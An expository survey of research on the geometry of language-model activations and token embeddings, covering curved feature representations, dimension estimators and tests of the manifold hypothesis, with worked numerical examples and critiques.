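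Two experiments tested whether the model uses these six dimensions. In the first, deleting them greatly worsened the model's predictions only where the next token was a line break. In the second, the text was about 50 characters wide, the current line had reached 42 characters, and the next word, "aluminum", did not fit. The researchers subtracted the average activation for 42 characters and added the average for another count. This changed whether the model predicted a line break, even when they changed the activation only within the six dimensions.

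Gurnee and colleagues also traced how the model uses the count. The model represents the width of earlier lines on a second curve. In the residual stream, matching points on the two curves have a cosine of only about 0.25. Certain attention heads apply matrices that rotate one curve relative to the other, so that a count lines up almost perfectly with a slightly larger width. These heads attend strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. Several heads do this with different offsets, and their outputs add up to a curve that represents the number of characters left in the line. Near the end of the network, the number of characters left and the length of the next word lie in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat boundary can separate cases where the word fits from cases where it doesn't.

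The researchers tested this explanation with the characters "@@", which mark positions in a common format for code changes. The heads that find the previous line break also attend to "@@". Inserting "@@" into the text about aluminum, without changing the length of the line, disrupted the model's prediction of a line break. Most of the 180 two-character strings they tried had only a moderate effect.

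A curve that bends through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts far enough apart to distinguish without long vectors. It also lets the attention heads compare two counts by rotation, which is impossible on a straight line. To keep the same spacing on a line, the activation for 150 would have to be very long, which is a problem because transformers rescale their activations before each step. Using a separate dimension for each count would be wasteful.

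### Why features might curve

Modell and colleagues connect the curves to cosine similarity. They define a feature as a set of values with a distance between each pair, such as the dates of the year with the distance measured in days. They assume that each value has its own direction and that the direction changes continuously with the value, so a cycle of values gives a closed loop and a range of values gives a curve with two ends. They also assume that for nearby values, the cosine similarity of their directions depends only on the distance d between the values and falls as d grows. For small d, the cosine similarity is then approximately 1 − cd², where c is a positive constant.

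The squared distance between two vectors of length 1 is 2 minus twice their cosine. A short step of d between values therefore corresponds to a step in activation space of length

√(2 − 2(1 − cd²)) = √(2c) · d.

A longer path is made up of short steps, so its length along the curve is also √(2c) times the distance it covers among the values. For example, if neighbouring dates have a cosine similarity of 0.98, each step is 0.2 long and the loop for a whole year is 73 long. The largest circle that vectors of length 1 can form has a circumference of only 6.28, so the loop has to wind. It needs extra dimensions to wind while keeping dates that are far apart in the year separate in the space.

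The theorem describes the curve's shape if the assumptions hold, but not why training should make them hold. Modell and colleagues suggest that one reason for extra dimensions is that they let later layers compute more functions of the feature linearly. A linear map can recover both z and z² from the curve (z, z²), but only z from a straight line.

Their tests used text embeddings from an OpenAI model for dates and colours, and activations from GPT-2 small for years. For dates, distances along the loop were nearly proportional to distances in the calendar (a correlation of 0.97), but the fit for colours was weaker. The years from 1900 to 1999 lay along a curve in almost perfect order, but recent years were too far apart to match the calendar. The fit was good (a correlation of 0.99) when the researchers replaced each year with the logarithm of its distance from 2019, the year of GPT-2's release.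 On this scale, the step from 1998 to 1999 is about six times as long as the step from 1900 to 1901.

A model could plausibly separate recent years more finely, but the researchers chose this scale after the obvious one had failed. Any unbroken curve that doesn't cross itself would pass the test if researchers could define distance as length along the curve. The result for dates is more convincing because the calendar fixes the distances in advance. Even for dates, the match appeared only after the researchers had reduced the embeddings to a few principal components, and the components they discarded often had clear structure.

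Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, start from the text instead. They observe that how often two months occur together depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. A table for the four seasons with this property might look like this:

| | spring | summer | autumn | winter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| spring | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
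| summer | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| autumn | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| winter | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 1 |

As in the earlier example of plants and animals, word2vec in effect uses the patterns that the table only rescales as coordinates. The patterns (1, 0, −1, 0), which contrasts spring with autumn, and (0, 1, 0, −1), which contrasts summer with winter, both have a factor of 0.8. Together they place spring, summer, autumn and winter at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1), which lie on a circle in calendar order. The pattern (1, 1, 1, 1) has a factor of 2.2 but gives every season the same coordinate. The last pattern, (1, −1, 1, −1), has a factor of 0.2. With each pattern properly scaled, the circle has a radius of 0.63, and the last pattern moves the seasons alternately 0.22 above and below its plane.

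Karkada and colleagues prove the general result for word embeddings. Each coordinate is a wave, and if co-occurrence fades exponentially with distance, the slowest waves are the largest. For a cycle such as the months, the slowest pair of waves makes a circle and the faster ones add ripples. Years do not wrap around, so they form an open curve with ripples. Embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations from large language models both matched these predictions.

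The circle also survived the removal of every co-occurrence of one month with another from the Wikipedia statistics. Words such as "ski" and "beach" occur at particular times of year, and their co-occurrences with the months are enough to restore the order. This makes the explanation more robust, because the circle doesn't depend on a handful of entries in the table. But the explanation doesn't cover everything that transformers do. "May" is also a verb, and when the text makes clear that it means the month, the circle becomes rounder from layer to layer, which a theory of fixed word vectors can't explain.

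Text statistics would also explain why GPT-2 has circles for days and months even though it cannot do arithmetic with them. They probably do not explain the counting curve, because documents do not state how many characters a line has reached, so there are no words for these counts whose co-occurrences could shape the curve. The computational benefit that Gurnee and colleagues describe is a more natural explanation.

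### Comparing shapes instead of assuming one

In the studies above, the researchers usually had a shape in mind before they measured how well it fitted. Tiblias, Bigoulaeva and colleagues (2025), in *Hypothesis-Driven Feature Manifold Analysis in LLMs via Supervised Multi-Dimensional Scaling*, make several shapes compete. Each shape is a rule for how far apart two labelled points should be. For dates, expressed as fractions of a year, the rules include the following:

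- On a line, the distance is the difference between the two dates, so 1 January and 1 October are about 0.75 apart.
- On a circle of radius 1, it is the straight-line distance across the circle, which for these dates is about 1.41, the same as between 1 January and 1 April.
- In clusters, it is 0 for equal labels and 1 for all others.

For each rule, the method finds the linear map from activations to three dimensions that best reproduces the required distances. It then tests the map on activations that it did not use for fitting. If pᵢⱼ is the distance between two mapped points and dᵢⱼ the distance that the rule requires, the error is

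S = Σ (pᵢⱼ − dᵢⱼ)² / Σ dᵢⱼ².

This quantity is called stress, and the shape with the lowest stress wins.

Tiblias and colleagues applied the method to short texts about three people, such as "Anna took a bus on the 16th of January", each followed by a question. At the end of the prompt, a circle usually fitted best when the question was who took the bus first, while clusters fitted best when it was who took the bus in a certain season. The dates were the same, so the shape depends on the task as well as the concept. Durations fitted a line with a logarithmic scale, although the researchers warn that a similar pattern for frequencies ("every day", "every three weeks") may come from the uneven spacing of their own labels. The best-fitting shapes were mostly the same across three model families and across Llama models with 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

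The shapes' scores were often close, and the researchers needed 500 rounds of resampling to establish a clear ranking. Resampling can show that a small difference in scores is stable, but it can't show that the lower-scoring shapes are absent. The method uses a separate linear map for each shape, so an activation could contain a circle in some dimensions and a line in others. Tiblias and colleagues consider it possible that models keep several shapes at once. The method also compares only the shapes on its list.

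As a causal test, they added noise to the dimensions the method had found in Llama-3.2-3B. Accuracy fell even when the noise was confined to two dimensions, while noise in random subspaces of fewer than 100 dimensions had no detectable effect. The model therefore uses the information in the dimensions the method found. But noise would lower accuracy in the same way if the points in those dimensions formed clusters instead of a circle, so this test provides little evidence about their shape.

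### Whether curves refute linearity

Kantamneni and Tegmark present the helix as evidence against the strongest form of the linear representation hypothesis, in which every feature is a single direction. However, their formula multiplies nine values by a fixed matrix, so the activation is a weighted sum of nine fixed directions, even though the weights are curved functions of the number it represents.

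A circle likewise needs only two fixed directions, and linear maps can recover a good deal of information from it. Suppose the seven days of the week are evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, and take the inner product of each day's vector with Tuesday's. Tuesday gives 1, Monday and Wednesday give 0.62, and the other days give negative numbers, so a linear probe with a threshold of 0.8 separates Tuesday from every other day. But no linear probe can read the number of the day from 1 to 7, because any linear function that rises along one side of the circle falls along the other.

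Ripples partly remove this limit. Each faster wave adds another function of the feature's value that the probe can use, and a sum of enough waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error. For a feature with one coordinate, this bound roughly halves when the number of components doubles. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, a linear probe accounts for 98.5 per cent of the variance in the character count, although the count lies on a curve that bends through six dimensions.

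The weaker claim, that each feature lies in a low-dimensional subspace, also needs care, because any small set of points lies in one. The averages for seven days always fit into six dimensions, and those for twelve months into eleven, so finding the days in a plane is a modest result. The 150 character counts could have filled 149 dimensions, so finding that they fit almost entirely into six is much more informative.

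A curved feature would be a more serious exception if it broke Olah's conditions on adding and scaling. For the days of the week, the evidence supports the condition on adding. *Spokes, not a Ring* takes excerpts of web text that end in a weekday and replaces the last word with each of the other six days. Changing the preceding text mostly moved all seven activations together, with some change of scale, and kept their arrangement the same. This is expected from the additive mixture if the preceding text contributes its own terms.

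### Curvature from templates and plots

The same web text shows how much a clean circle depends on the choice of prompts. Before the researchers corrected for context, the activations for a single weekday had a typical scatter of 0.65 times the circle's radius, and neighbouring days were only 0.90 radii apart. When they subtracted the average over the seven versions of each excerpt, the scatter fell to 0.23 and seven clusters appeared. A template such as "On Monday, she missed her train" has a similar effect because only the day changes. The circle is a property of the model, but it describes how activations differ when everything else stays fixed. A plot of ordinary activations would mostly show overlapping clouds.

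Averaging also hides scatter. The counting curve passes through 150 averages, but probes that estimate the count from single activations are typically off by about five characters. Individual activations therefore form a shape more like a thick tube, and measurements of the averages can't show whether the tube's cross-section is smooth.

How well a curve fits also depends on the range of values. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) fits an idealised helix to the activations for character counts in another model. It reports that before any fine-tuning the helix accounts for 69 per cent of the variance for counts between 20 and 150 characters, but only 18 per cent for counts between 20 and 300.

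PCA plots can make a curve look simpler than it is. In the example of the seasons, the two largest components that distinguish the seasons show a perfect circle, and only the next one shows that the points alternate above and below the circle's plane. Modell and colleagues found such a component in Mistral 7B's representations of days and months, which had looked like circles in two-dimensional plots. PCA would also produce a circle for any set of points whose similarities followed the table of seasons, whether or not the model represented anything between spring and summer. The plot is evidence that neighbours in the cycle are more alike than other pairs, but it doesn't establish that they lie on a continuous curve, as the word "manifold" implies.

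Bhalla and colleagues, most of whom work at the interpretability company Goodfire, combine templates with PCA to find curved shapes for age, temperature, days and colour in Llama3.1-8B. They also report that the model's outputs change smoothly when they move activations between average activations. They describe the word "manifold" as "partly convention" and "partly hope", and in practice use it to mean a curved, low-dimensional structure that activations appear to lie on. They adopt the strict mathematical definition as a working assumption and consider it an open problem whether real activations satisfy it.

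## Whether activations as a whole form a manifold

Each circle or helix in the previous section comes from a single feature. The manifold hypothesis is usually a claim about all the activations that a model produces at one layer. Finding that the weekdays lie on a smooth circle is not evidence for this claim, because smooth features can add up to a set of activations that is not smooth.

### Manifolds, reach and dimension

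Li and Sarwate (2025) give the standard definition of a manifold in *Unraveling the Localized Latents*. Apart from two technical conditions, a manifold of dimension n is a space in which every point has a neighbourhood that we can bend and stretch into ordinary n-dimensional space without tearing or gluing. A circle is a one-dimensional manifold, because a short stretch around any point straightens into a line segment. A figure eight is not a manifold, because four arms meet at the crossing. The outline of a square is a manifold, since the definition allows corners, but it is not a smooth manifold, which must also look flat under enough magnification.

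The reach of a surface depends on how sharply it bends and how close it comes to itself. *Testing the Manifold Hypothesis* (Fefferman, Mitter and Narayanan, 2013) defines it as the largest distance τ such that every point closer than τ to the surface has only one nearest point on it. A circle of radius 1 has a reach of 1, because its centre is equally far from every point on it. Two parallel lines one unit apart have a reach of 0.5. The outline of a square has a reach of 0, because points on the diagonal inside a corner are equally close to two sides, however near the corner they are.

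Pointwise dimension is defined at a single point x. Let μ(B(x, r)) be the probability that a random activation falls within distance r of x. The pointwise dimension is

d(x) = lim log μ(B(x, r)) / log r, as r shrinks to 0.

If activations are spread evenly over a sheet, halving r divides the probability by four, so the dimension is 2. On a curve, halving r halves the probability, so the dimension is 1. If one exact activation has a positive probability c, the numerator stays near log c while log r goes to minus infinity, so the dimension at that activation is 0.

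### One manifold or many pieces

The manifold hypothesis is that a cloud of points lies on or near a manifold with far fewer dimensions than the space around it. Without further limits, this is true of any finite dataset, because a long enough curve can pass through every point. Fefferman and colleagues therefore fix a dimension d, a maximum volume V, a minimum reach τ and an allowed average squared distance from the data. Their algorithm reports either that a manifold fits within limits a constant factor looser than these, or that none fits within limits a constant factor tighter. The number of data points they require grows at least as fast as V/τᵈ. For a 20-dimensional manifold with a volume of 1 and a reach of 0.1, V/τᵈ is 10²⁰. Researchers who study activations usually estimate a dimension instead, which is much easier but assumes that the manifold exists.

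A weaker version of the hypothesis allows several manifolds of different dimensions that do not touch. The dimensions must differ for this version to be weaker, because separate pieces of equal dimension still count as one manifold. *Verifying the Union of Manifolds Hypothesis for Image Data* (Brown, Caterini and colleagues, 2022) motivates it with handwritten digits, since an 8 can vary in more ways than a 1. Brown and colleagues estimated the dimension of each class of images in six datasets and found that it varied widely between classes in all but one dataset.

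In a stratified space, the pieces can also touch. Each piece, or stratum, is a smooth manifold, and its edge consists of pieces of lower dimension. The three-pointed star from the first section has four strata: the centre and three rays without their endpoint. Li and Sarwate proposed that the last-layer activations of language models form such a space. They trained a network to sort activations from six text datasets into five groups, then counted how many principal components were needed to capture 75 per cent of the variance in each group. For Llama-3.2-1B, the counts ranged from 2 to 16. This is weak evidence, because they fixed the number of groups in advance and almost any uneven cloud would split into groups with different counts. The counts can also differ from the dimension of a curved stratum, since principal components measure flat directions. A circle, for example, is one-dimensional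 but needs two components.

### Why the hypothesis needs a scale

Strictly speaking, a language model's activations have dimension zero. The vocabulary is finite, so all possible prompts can be numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and each prompt gives one activation per layer and position. Schulte and Rügamer (2026) prove in *Rethinking Intrinsic Dimension Estimation in Neural Representations* that the pointwise dimension is therefore zero at every layer. If prompts also have a maximum length, there are only finitely many activations, and a smooth curve can pass through all of them.

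One way to make the hypothesis meaningful is to restrict it to a range of scales. A beach is made of separate grains but looks like a surface from a metre away. Activations could likewise resemble a surface at distances larger than the gaps between neighbours and smaller than the width of the whole cloud. The alternative is to treat the observed activations as samples from an idealised continuous source. Schulte and Rügamer find this natural for images, because light varies continuously before a camera records it, but not for words, because there are no intermediate values between them. For language models, a claim about a range of scales is therefore easier to defend.

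### What sparse superposition predicts

If activations are sparse sums of directions with strengths that are never negative, the cloud consists of the flat-sided cones that Mackey and colleagues described, and it is generally not a manifold. A small case shows why. Suppose that a three-dimensional space holds four features, with the directions

(1, 1, 1), (1, −1, −1), (−1, 1, −1) and (−1, −1, 1),

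and that at most two are active at a time. These directions point to the corners of a regular tetrahedron.

When only feature 1 is active, the activation lies on a ray from the origin. When features 1 and 2 are both active, it lies on the flat wedge between their rays, which are about 109 degrees apart. Four features form six pairs, so there are six wedges. The wedges for pairs 1–2, 1–3 and 1–4 meet along the ray of feature 1, like three pages at the spine of a book. Cutting along the spine leaves three pieces, whereas cutting a flat sheet along a line leaves two. The neighbourhood of the spine therefore cannot be bent into a flat sheet, so the cloud is not a manifold. A soap film on a tetrahedral wire frame has the same shape near its centre.

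Every feature in this example is a regular, straight ray, so the singularities come only from features switching on and off in different combinations. Terminology can hide the conflict. For example, *Structural Instability of Feature Composition* (2026) defines this kind of union of cones but calls it a "k-Sparse Manifold".

The number of pieces that meet along a crease depends on the number of features. With three perpendicular features, at most two of them active at a time, two quarter-planes meet along each ray, like the floor and walls in the corner of a room. That surface is a manifold, but the creases keep it from being smooth. If the three directions instead lie 120 degrees apart in a plane, as in a colour example in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026), the wedges between them fill the plane and there are no creases. In general,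 if at most k of n features are active at a time and the space is large enough to keep the pieces apart, n − k + 1 pieces meet wherever k − 1 features are active. With a million features and at most ten active, 999,991 pieces meet wherever nine are active.

The shape also depends on which features occur together. If the four features in the example occur only in the pairs 1–2, 2–3, 3–4 and 4–1, just two wedges meet along each ray, and the result is again a creased sheet. Three wedges can meet along a feature's ray only if that feature occurs in pairs with at least three others.

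Pointwise dimension also depends on how often each combination of features occurs. It is 2 inside a wedge. If a positive fraction of texts activate only feature 1, the dimension on that feature's ray is 1. If a positive fraction activate no features, the dimension at the origin is 0.

Real activations would not show such sharp edges. *Structuring Sparsity* (2026), which models activations as sums of low-dimensional parts, adds random Gaussian noise in every direction. Strictly, the cloud then has the full dimension of the space at every point, so the exact singularities vanish. The three pages remain visible only at distances larger than the noise. If the noise is about 0.1, a second feature with a strength of 0.05 is undetectable, and the pages merge near the spine. Small errors also add up across many dimensions, so noise of 0.01 in each of 4,096 coordinates has a typical length of 0.01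 × √4,096 = 0.64.

Dense activity can also remove the singularities. If up to three of the four features are active at once, their combinations fill the whole three-dimensional space, which is a manifold. Claude 3 Sonnet's autoencoders have a few hundred active atoms per token. If these correspond to real features and the model has thousands of dimensions, their combinations would be far from filling the space. A feature that is active in every text doesn't remove the singularities, because it turns the three pages into three slabs that still meet. But if feature strengths fade to tiny values without ever reaching zero, the activations form a cloud with no exact edges, which looks like joined sheets from far enough away.

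### Estimating dimension from neighbours

The most common estimator in this literature is TwoNN, short for "two nearest neighbours", which Facco and colleagues introduced in 2017. For each of N points, it uses the distance r₁ to the nearest other point and the distance r₂ to the second nearest. The estimate is

N / Σ log(r₂/r₁).

A point's second-nearest neighbour is usually much farther away than its nearest in few dimensions, but only slightly farther in many. Suppose points are spread evenly in d dimensions around a given point, whose nearest and second-nearest neighbours are at distances r₁ and r₂. The nearest neighbour is equally likely to be anywhere in the ball of radius r₂ around the point. A ball of half that radius has a fraction (1/2)ᵈ of the volume, so this is the chance that r₂ is more than twice r₁. The same argument for every other ratio shows that log(r₂/r₁) averages 1/d.

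If four points have ratios of 1.2, 1.5, 1.9 and 2.2, the natural logarithms are about 0.18, 0.41, 0.64 and 0.79, which add up to 2.02. Dividing the number of points by this sum gives 4/2.02, or about 2, as expected for a sheet. In 20 dimensions, the average logarithm is only 0.05, so the second neighbour is typically 5 per cent farther than the first, and small disturbances have a large effect on the estimate.

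The argument depends on the density of points hardly changing between a point and its second neighbour. In high dimensions, a few thousand points are too sparse for this to hold. Schulte and Rügamer drew 5,000 points from balls of known dimension and found that TwoNN underestimated the dimension, by a margin that grew steeply as the true dimension increased. Hadfield (2026), in *Patnaik-Pearson intrinsic dimension for internal representations of neural networks*, also found underestimates on artificial data. Noise can have the opposite effect, because an estimator that uses only the closest points can't distinguish a noisy curve from a many-dimensional blob.

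TwoNN also returns a single number for any cloud of points, whether or not they form a manifold. For a large sample from the six wedges, it would return about 2, because most points lie well inside a wedge, where their nearest neighbours are on the same wedge. Averaging can also hide differences between regions, an objection that *Exploring the Stratified Space Structure of an RL Game* (2025) raises after finding clusters of different dimensions inside a game-playing network.

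### The rise and fall across layers

In 2019, Ansuini and colleagues found that the estimated dimension of activations in image networks rises and then falls from layer to layer. *Local and Global Regimes of Geometric Complexity in Language Model Representations* (Osman, Baroni and Macocco, 2026) recounts that Cheng and colleagues later found a similar peak in the middle layers of language models and interpreted it as a phase in which models gather abstract information about the text.

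*Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (Mabrok, 2026) uses such estimates to argue that activations after the embedding layer lie on a smooth manifold. In six models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters, the TwoNN estimate of dimension peaked at 19 to 22, although the activation spaces had 768 to 2,048 dimensions. Each estimate used about 1,800 activations, so the true figures could be higher. The paper's evidence for smoothness is that small neighbourhoods were nearly flat. But the wedges in the earlier example are also flat everywhere except where they meet, so flatness at most points cannot distinguish a smooth manifold from sparse superposition.

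Schulte and Rügamer argue that the rising estimates can't reflect a rise in true dimension. Their proof applies to Lipschitz maps, which never multiply the distance between two points by more than some fixed number L. Such a map can stretch or fold a curve but can't spread it into a sheet. A Lipschitz map f sends every point within r of x to within Lr of f(x), so the ball of radius Lr around f(x) contains at least as much probability as the ball of radius r around x. If the probability within r of x shrinks like rᵈ as r goes to 0, the probability around f(x) can't shrink faster, so the dimension there is at most d.

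Schulte and Rügamer then estimated the dimension of activations at the last position of 10,000 Wikipedia prompts. The estimates rose in the early layers of Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B and Pythia-6.9B. They conclude that such patterns are "not at all indicative" of the true dimension, even in relative terms.

These models meet the theorem's Lipschitz condition. Standard attention satisfies it only for bounded inputs, and the models keep the inputs bounded by rescaling activations before each attention step. However, the theorem also requires each layer's activations to be a function of the activations measured at the previous layer. This holds for an image network when researchers measure whole layers, but not for the last position of a transformer, because attention brings in information from earlier positions, as Schulte and Rügamer themselves describe.

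If every prompt ends in "the", all the last-position embeddings are the same point, which has dimension 0. If attention then adds half of an earlier activation that varies along a line, the new last-position activations also lie on a line, so their dimension rises from 0 to 1 even though the layer is Lipschitz. A Lipschitz layer can't raise the dimension of the full list of activations at all positions. But if each of 100 tokens could vary along its own line, the full list would have 100 dimensions, and the last position could rise from 1 to as many as 100. The theorem therefore does not show that the rise in the three language models is spurious. The proof that every layer has dimension zero does show that the estimates are not the exact dimension, but it would show the same of any positive estimate.

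Estimates can also rise because they use finite distances, while the theorem concerns the limit as distances approach zero. For example, if a strip is 1 unit long and 0.001 wide, with points about 0.01 apart, TwoNN gives about 1, although the strip has two dimensions. If a layer multiplies the width by 1,000, the estimate rises to about 2, but the true dimension is still 2. This supports Schulte and Rügamer's claim that the estimates do not track the true dimension, even in image networks. The rise would still reflect a real change in the shape of the point cloud.

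Schulte and Rügamer's own explanation is of this kind. In the early layers, the distances to near and far neighbours grow by similar amounts, which moves their ratios towards 1. If r₁ and r₂ go from 1 and 1.2 to 2 and 2.2, the logarithm of their ratio falls from 0.18 to 0.10. With these distances at every point, the estimated dimension would rise from 5.5 to 10.5. The activations also get longer from layer to layer, but that alone cannot raise the estimate, because doubling every activation leaves the ratios unchanged.

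The number of coordinates stays at 4,096 throughout, and the average cosine similarity between prompts barely changes in most layers, so neither explains the rise. In all three models, the estimated dimension rose and fell much like the entropy of the variance, which measures how evenly the variance is spread over perpendicular directions. Two directions with equal variance have an entropy of 0.69, while a 90 to 10 per cent split gives 0.33. Schulte and Rügamer suggest that the estimates mainly reflect this spread, though their evidence is that the curves look similar, not an experiment that varies one and measures the effect on the other. By contrast, a measure that Hadfield derived by assuming the cloud is Gaussian fell through the layers of BERT-base and a small DeepSeek model.

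An estimated dimension can be informative even if it is not the dimension of a manifold. *The Geometry of Tokens in Internal Representations of Large Language Models* (2025) reports that prompts whose next tokens are harder to predict have activations with higher estimated dimension. Its estimates use the activations of tokens within one prompt, whereas Schulte and Rügamer use one activation from each of many prompts.

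The choice of texts and neighbours can even reverse a comparison. Osman and colleagues collected 10,000 activations at a time from Qwen3-8B, each at the noun that ended a passage, and varied the number of different nouns. Their estimator compares the distances from an activation to two of its neighbours, such as the 8th and 16th nearest, rather than to the two nearest. With 100 nouns and 100 passages for each, the 16 nearest neighbours in the early and middle layers almost always belonged to the same noun, so an estimate from the 8th and 16th measures how the activation for one word varies with its context. The 128th and 256th neighbours must both belong to other nouns, so an estimate from them measures how different nouns are arranged.

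The switch between the two begins when the farther neighbour's rank equals the number of passages per noun, which Osman and colleagues confirmed in eight models. The middle-layer peak appeared on both sides of the switch, so it is not an artefact of one scale. At the switch, a second, sharper peak appeared in the late layers, which they attribute to the estimator moving from one kind of neighbour to the other.

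In ordinary text, nouns had a higher estimated dimension than prepositions in nearly every layer. This may not mean that nouns' meanings vary in more ways, because the sample contained more than 2,600 different nouns and only about 43 prepositions. When Osman and colleagues used 25 words of each kind, with 400 passages per word, the prepositions had the higher estimated dimension.

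## Singularities in the token embeddings

The dimension estimates in the previous section assume there is a manifold to measure. In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) tested that assumption on token embeddings instead of activations. An embedding table does not depend on a choice of texts, and anyone with a model's weights can compute every distance in it. Because a finite set of points cannot fill a surface, they treated the tokens as a sample from an underlying space and asked whether that space could be a smooth manifold.

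### Counting tokens in a growing ball

The test starts from one token and measures the distance from its embedding to every other embedding in the table. It then counts N(r), the number of tokens within distance r. As with pointwise dimension, if tokens are spread evenly over a surface of dimension d, the count grows like the d-th power of the radius:

N(r) ≈ C·rᵈ, so log N(r) ≈ log C + d·log r.

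On a plot with logarithmic axes, this is a straight line with slope d. For example, if a flat sheet has 10 tokens within distance 1, it has about 40 within distance 2, and the slope is log(40/10)/log 2 = 2. The slope can be much steeper in real embedding tables. Around the token "#" in GPT-2, it is about 53, so increasing the radius from 3.8 to 4.0 multiplies the count by about 15.

A manifold has the same dimension around every point, so the slope should stay constant while the ball is smaller than the manifold's reach. The test checks for a radius where the slope changes. It rejects the manifold hypothesis for that token if the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce such a large change, is below 0.001.

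This first version of the test also rejects some smooth shapes. Suppose tokens cover a ribbon 100 units long and 2 units wide, and the ball is centred on its middle line. Up to a radius of 1, the ball lies inside the ribbon and the slope is 2. A much larger ball extends past both edges, so the count grows only along the ribbon's length and the slope approaches 1. The ribbon is smooth, but it has edges, which the strict definition of a manifold rules out.

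Robinson and colleagues therefore also test a more lenient hypothesis, that the space is a fibre bundle. Every small region of a fibre bundle is a product of a base (the ribbon's length) and a fibre (its width), and the fibres have the same shape everywhere. Formally, they require a smooth map from the token space T onto a lower-dimensional space S, with a derivative matrix whose rank equals the dimension of S at every point. An embedding table might have this form if meaning varied over long distances and noise over short ones. They prove in their first theorem that the slope for a fibre bundle starts at the dimension of T and can only fall as the radius grows. A significant fall therefore rejects only the manifold hypothesis, while a significant rise rejects both. They test for a rise separately at smaller and larger radii.

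A shape like a lollipop produces a rise in the slope. Suppose the stick has 10 tokens per unit of length, the disc has 100 per unit of area, and the chosen token is on the stick, 1 unit from a large disc. There are 10 tokens within a radius of 0.5 and 20 within 1, so the slope is 1. Within a radius of 2 there are 30 tokens on the stick and about 246 on the disc, so the slope is log(276/20)/log 2 ≈ 3.8. This is more than the disc's dimension of 2 because many of the disc's tokens come into range at once, so the second slope is not a reliable estimate of dimension. But the rise shows that the piece around the token joins something larger.

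### One token in a thousand

Robinson and colleagues ran the tests on four open models. The table shows how many tokens rejected each hypothesis.

| Model | Tokens | Manifold | Bundle, smaller radius | Bundle, larger radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 12 | 7 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 0 | 1 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 1 | 2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 0 | 0 |

In all, 195 tokens rejected the manifold hypothesis, or about 0.12 per cent, and 23 rejected the bundle hypothesis.

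A single true singularity is enough to show that a space is not a manifold, so finding singularities at only a small share of tokens does not by itself weaken the conclusion. Few points usually lie near a singularity anyway, just as few lie near the spine in the earlier example of a book's pages. The other 99.9 per cent of tokens are not evidence of smoothness, since the test may have been too weak to detect a change around them.

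The more serious problem is that a threshold of 0.001 produces some rejections even in a perfectly smooth table. If the threshold applies to each token separately, chance would produce about 50 rejections each in GPT-2 and Pythia and 32 each in Llemma and Mistral, close to the numbers observed. Robinson and colleagues say their smallest p-values account for multiple testing. If this correction covers the whole vocabulary, chance cannot explain the rejections. If it doesn't, the evidence comes from the tokens with the smallest p-values. Across the four models, 18 tokens have p-values below 0.00001, where chance would give about two. They include "chemist" in GPT-2, "clojure" in Llemma, "ember" in Mistral and "psychotic" in Pythia.

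### Sharp bends and uneven crowding

The test can reject a token that is not at a singularity. Suppose a smooth curve runs straight for a long way, turns round and comes back 1 unit from its first strand. Around a token on one strand, the slope is 1 until the ball reaches the other strand. The ball contains 2 units of curve at a radius of 1 and about 7.5 at a radius of 2, so the average slope between those radii is 1.9. The test avoids this mistake only if the radii stay below the reach. Robinson and colleagues estimated the reach by inspecting the plots for a random sample of tokens, and they acknowledge that it is difficult to estimate from data. They call a rejected token "irregular", which covers both singularities and high curvature.

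The test also cannot rule out every manifold, because some smooth curve passes through all the points of any finite table. But a rejection at a token can show that a manifold through the tokens would have to bend sharply there. This still matters for methods that interpolate between embeddings, because they work poorly near sharp bends.

Uneven token density is another possible cause. Suppose all tokens lie on a straight line, with 10 per unit of length within distance 1 of a rare token and 100 per unit farther out. There are 20 tokens within distance 1 and 220 within distance 2, so the slope rises from 1 to about 3.5. This doesn't affect the theorem, which describes very small balls, where a smoothly varying density is almost constant. In a real table, a ball has to be large enough to contain some tokens, so the density can vary within it.

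Robinson and colleagues also plot the tokens around "ember" in Mistral, reduced from 4,096 dimensions to three. They suggest that "ember" and "P" are cusps, or sharp exposed points, and that ":" and "ly" are pinch points, where the space narrows to a point between two wider parts. But of these four, only "ember" is among the 40 Mistral tokens that the test rejected. Reducing the embeddings to three dimensions can also create pinches that the original space doesn't have, just as the shadows of two wires can cross when the wires don't touch.

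Their other argument is that the slope at small radii, which estimates the dimension near a token, varies greatly across the whole table. In GPT-2, a quarter of the estimates are below 20, the median is 389, and a quarter are above 531. A connected manifold has the same dimension everywhere, so estimates this varied would rule one out if they were accurate.

### Short vectors near the origin

*A Hub of Short Rows Inflates Intrinsic Dimension Estimation of Token Embeddings* (Quemy, 2026) traced many of the high estimates to a group of unusually short embeddings, which it calls a hub. Two perpendicular vectors of lengths a and b are √(a² + b²) apart. If embeddings are nearly perpendicular and most have length 1, two ordinary embeddings are about 1.41 apart, but an ordinary embedding and one of length 0.1 are only about 1.005 apart. The nearest neighbours of an ordinary token are therefore all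 short vectors, at almost the same distance from it.

TwoNN, the two-neighbour estimator from the previous section, gives a high dimension when a token's two nearest neighbours are almost equally far away. Distances of 1.000 and 1.002 correspond to a dimension of about 500. The volume test has the same weakness. If a ball contains 1 token at radius 0.99 and 500 at radius 1.01, the log-log slope between those radii is about 311, regardless of how the other tokens are arranged.

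Quemy ran Robinson and colleagues' code on 4,000 GPT-2 tokens, before and after removing the shortest tenth of the table's embeddings. The median small-radius dimension fell from 507 to 41. (The starting value differs from 389 because of the sample and the choice of radii.) The share of tokens with a dimension above 300 fell from 82 per cent to zero. At larger radii, the median rose only from 46 to 57, because the short vectors had no special role among distant neighbours.

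Using a different estimator, Quemy found that removing the short embeddings lowered the estimated dimension for 93.5 per cent of the remaining tokens. The removed tokens had a median dimension of 14, so the removal did not simply delete the tokens with high estimates. Scaling every embedding to length 1, without removing any, gave the same median for the table as removing the short ones.

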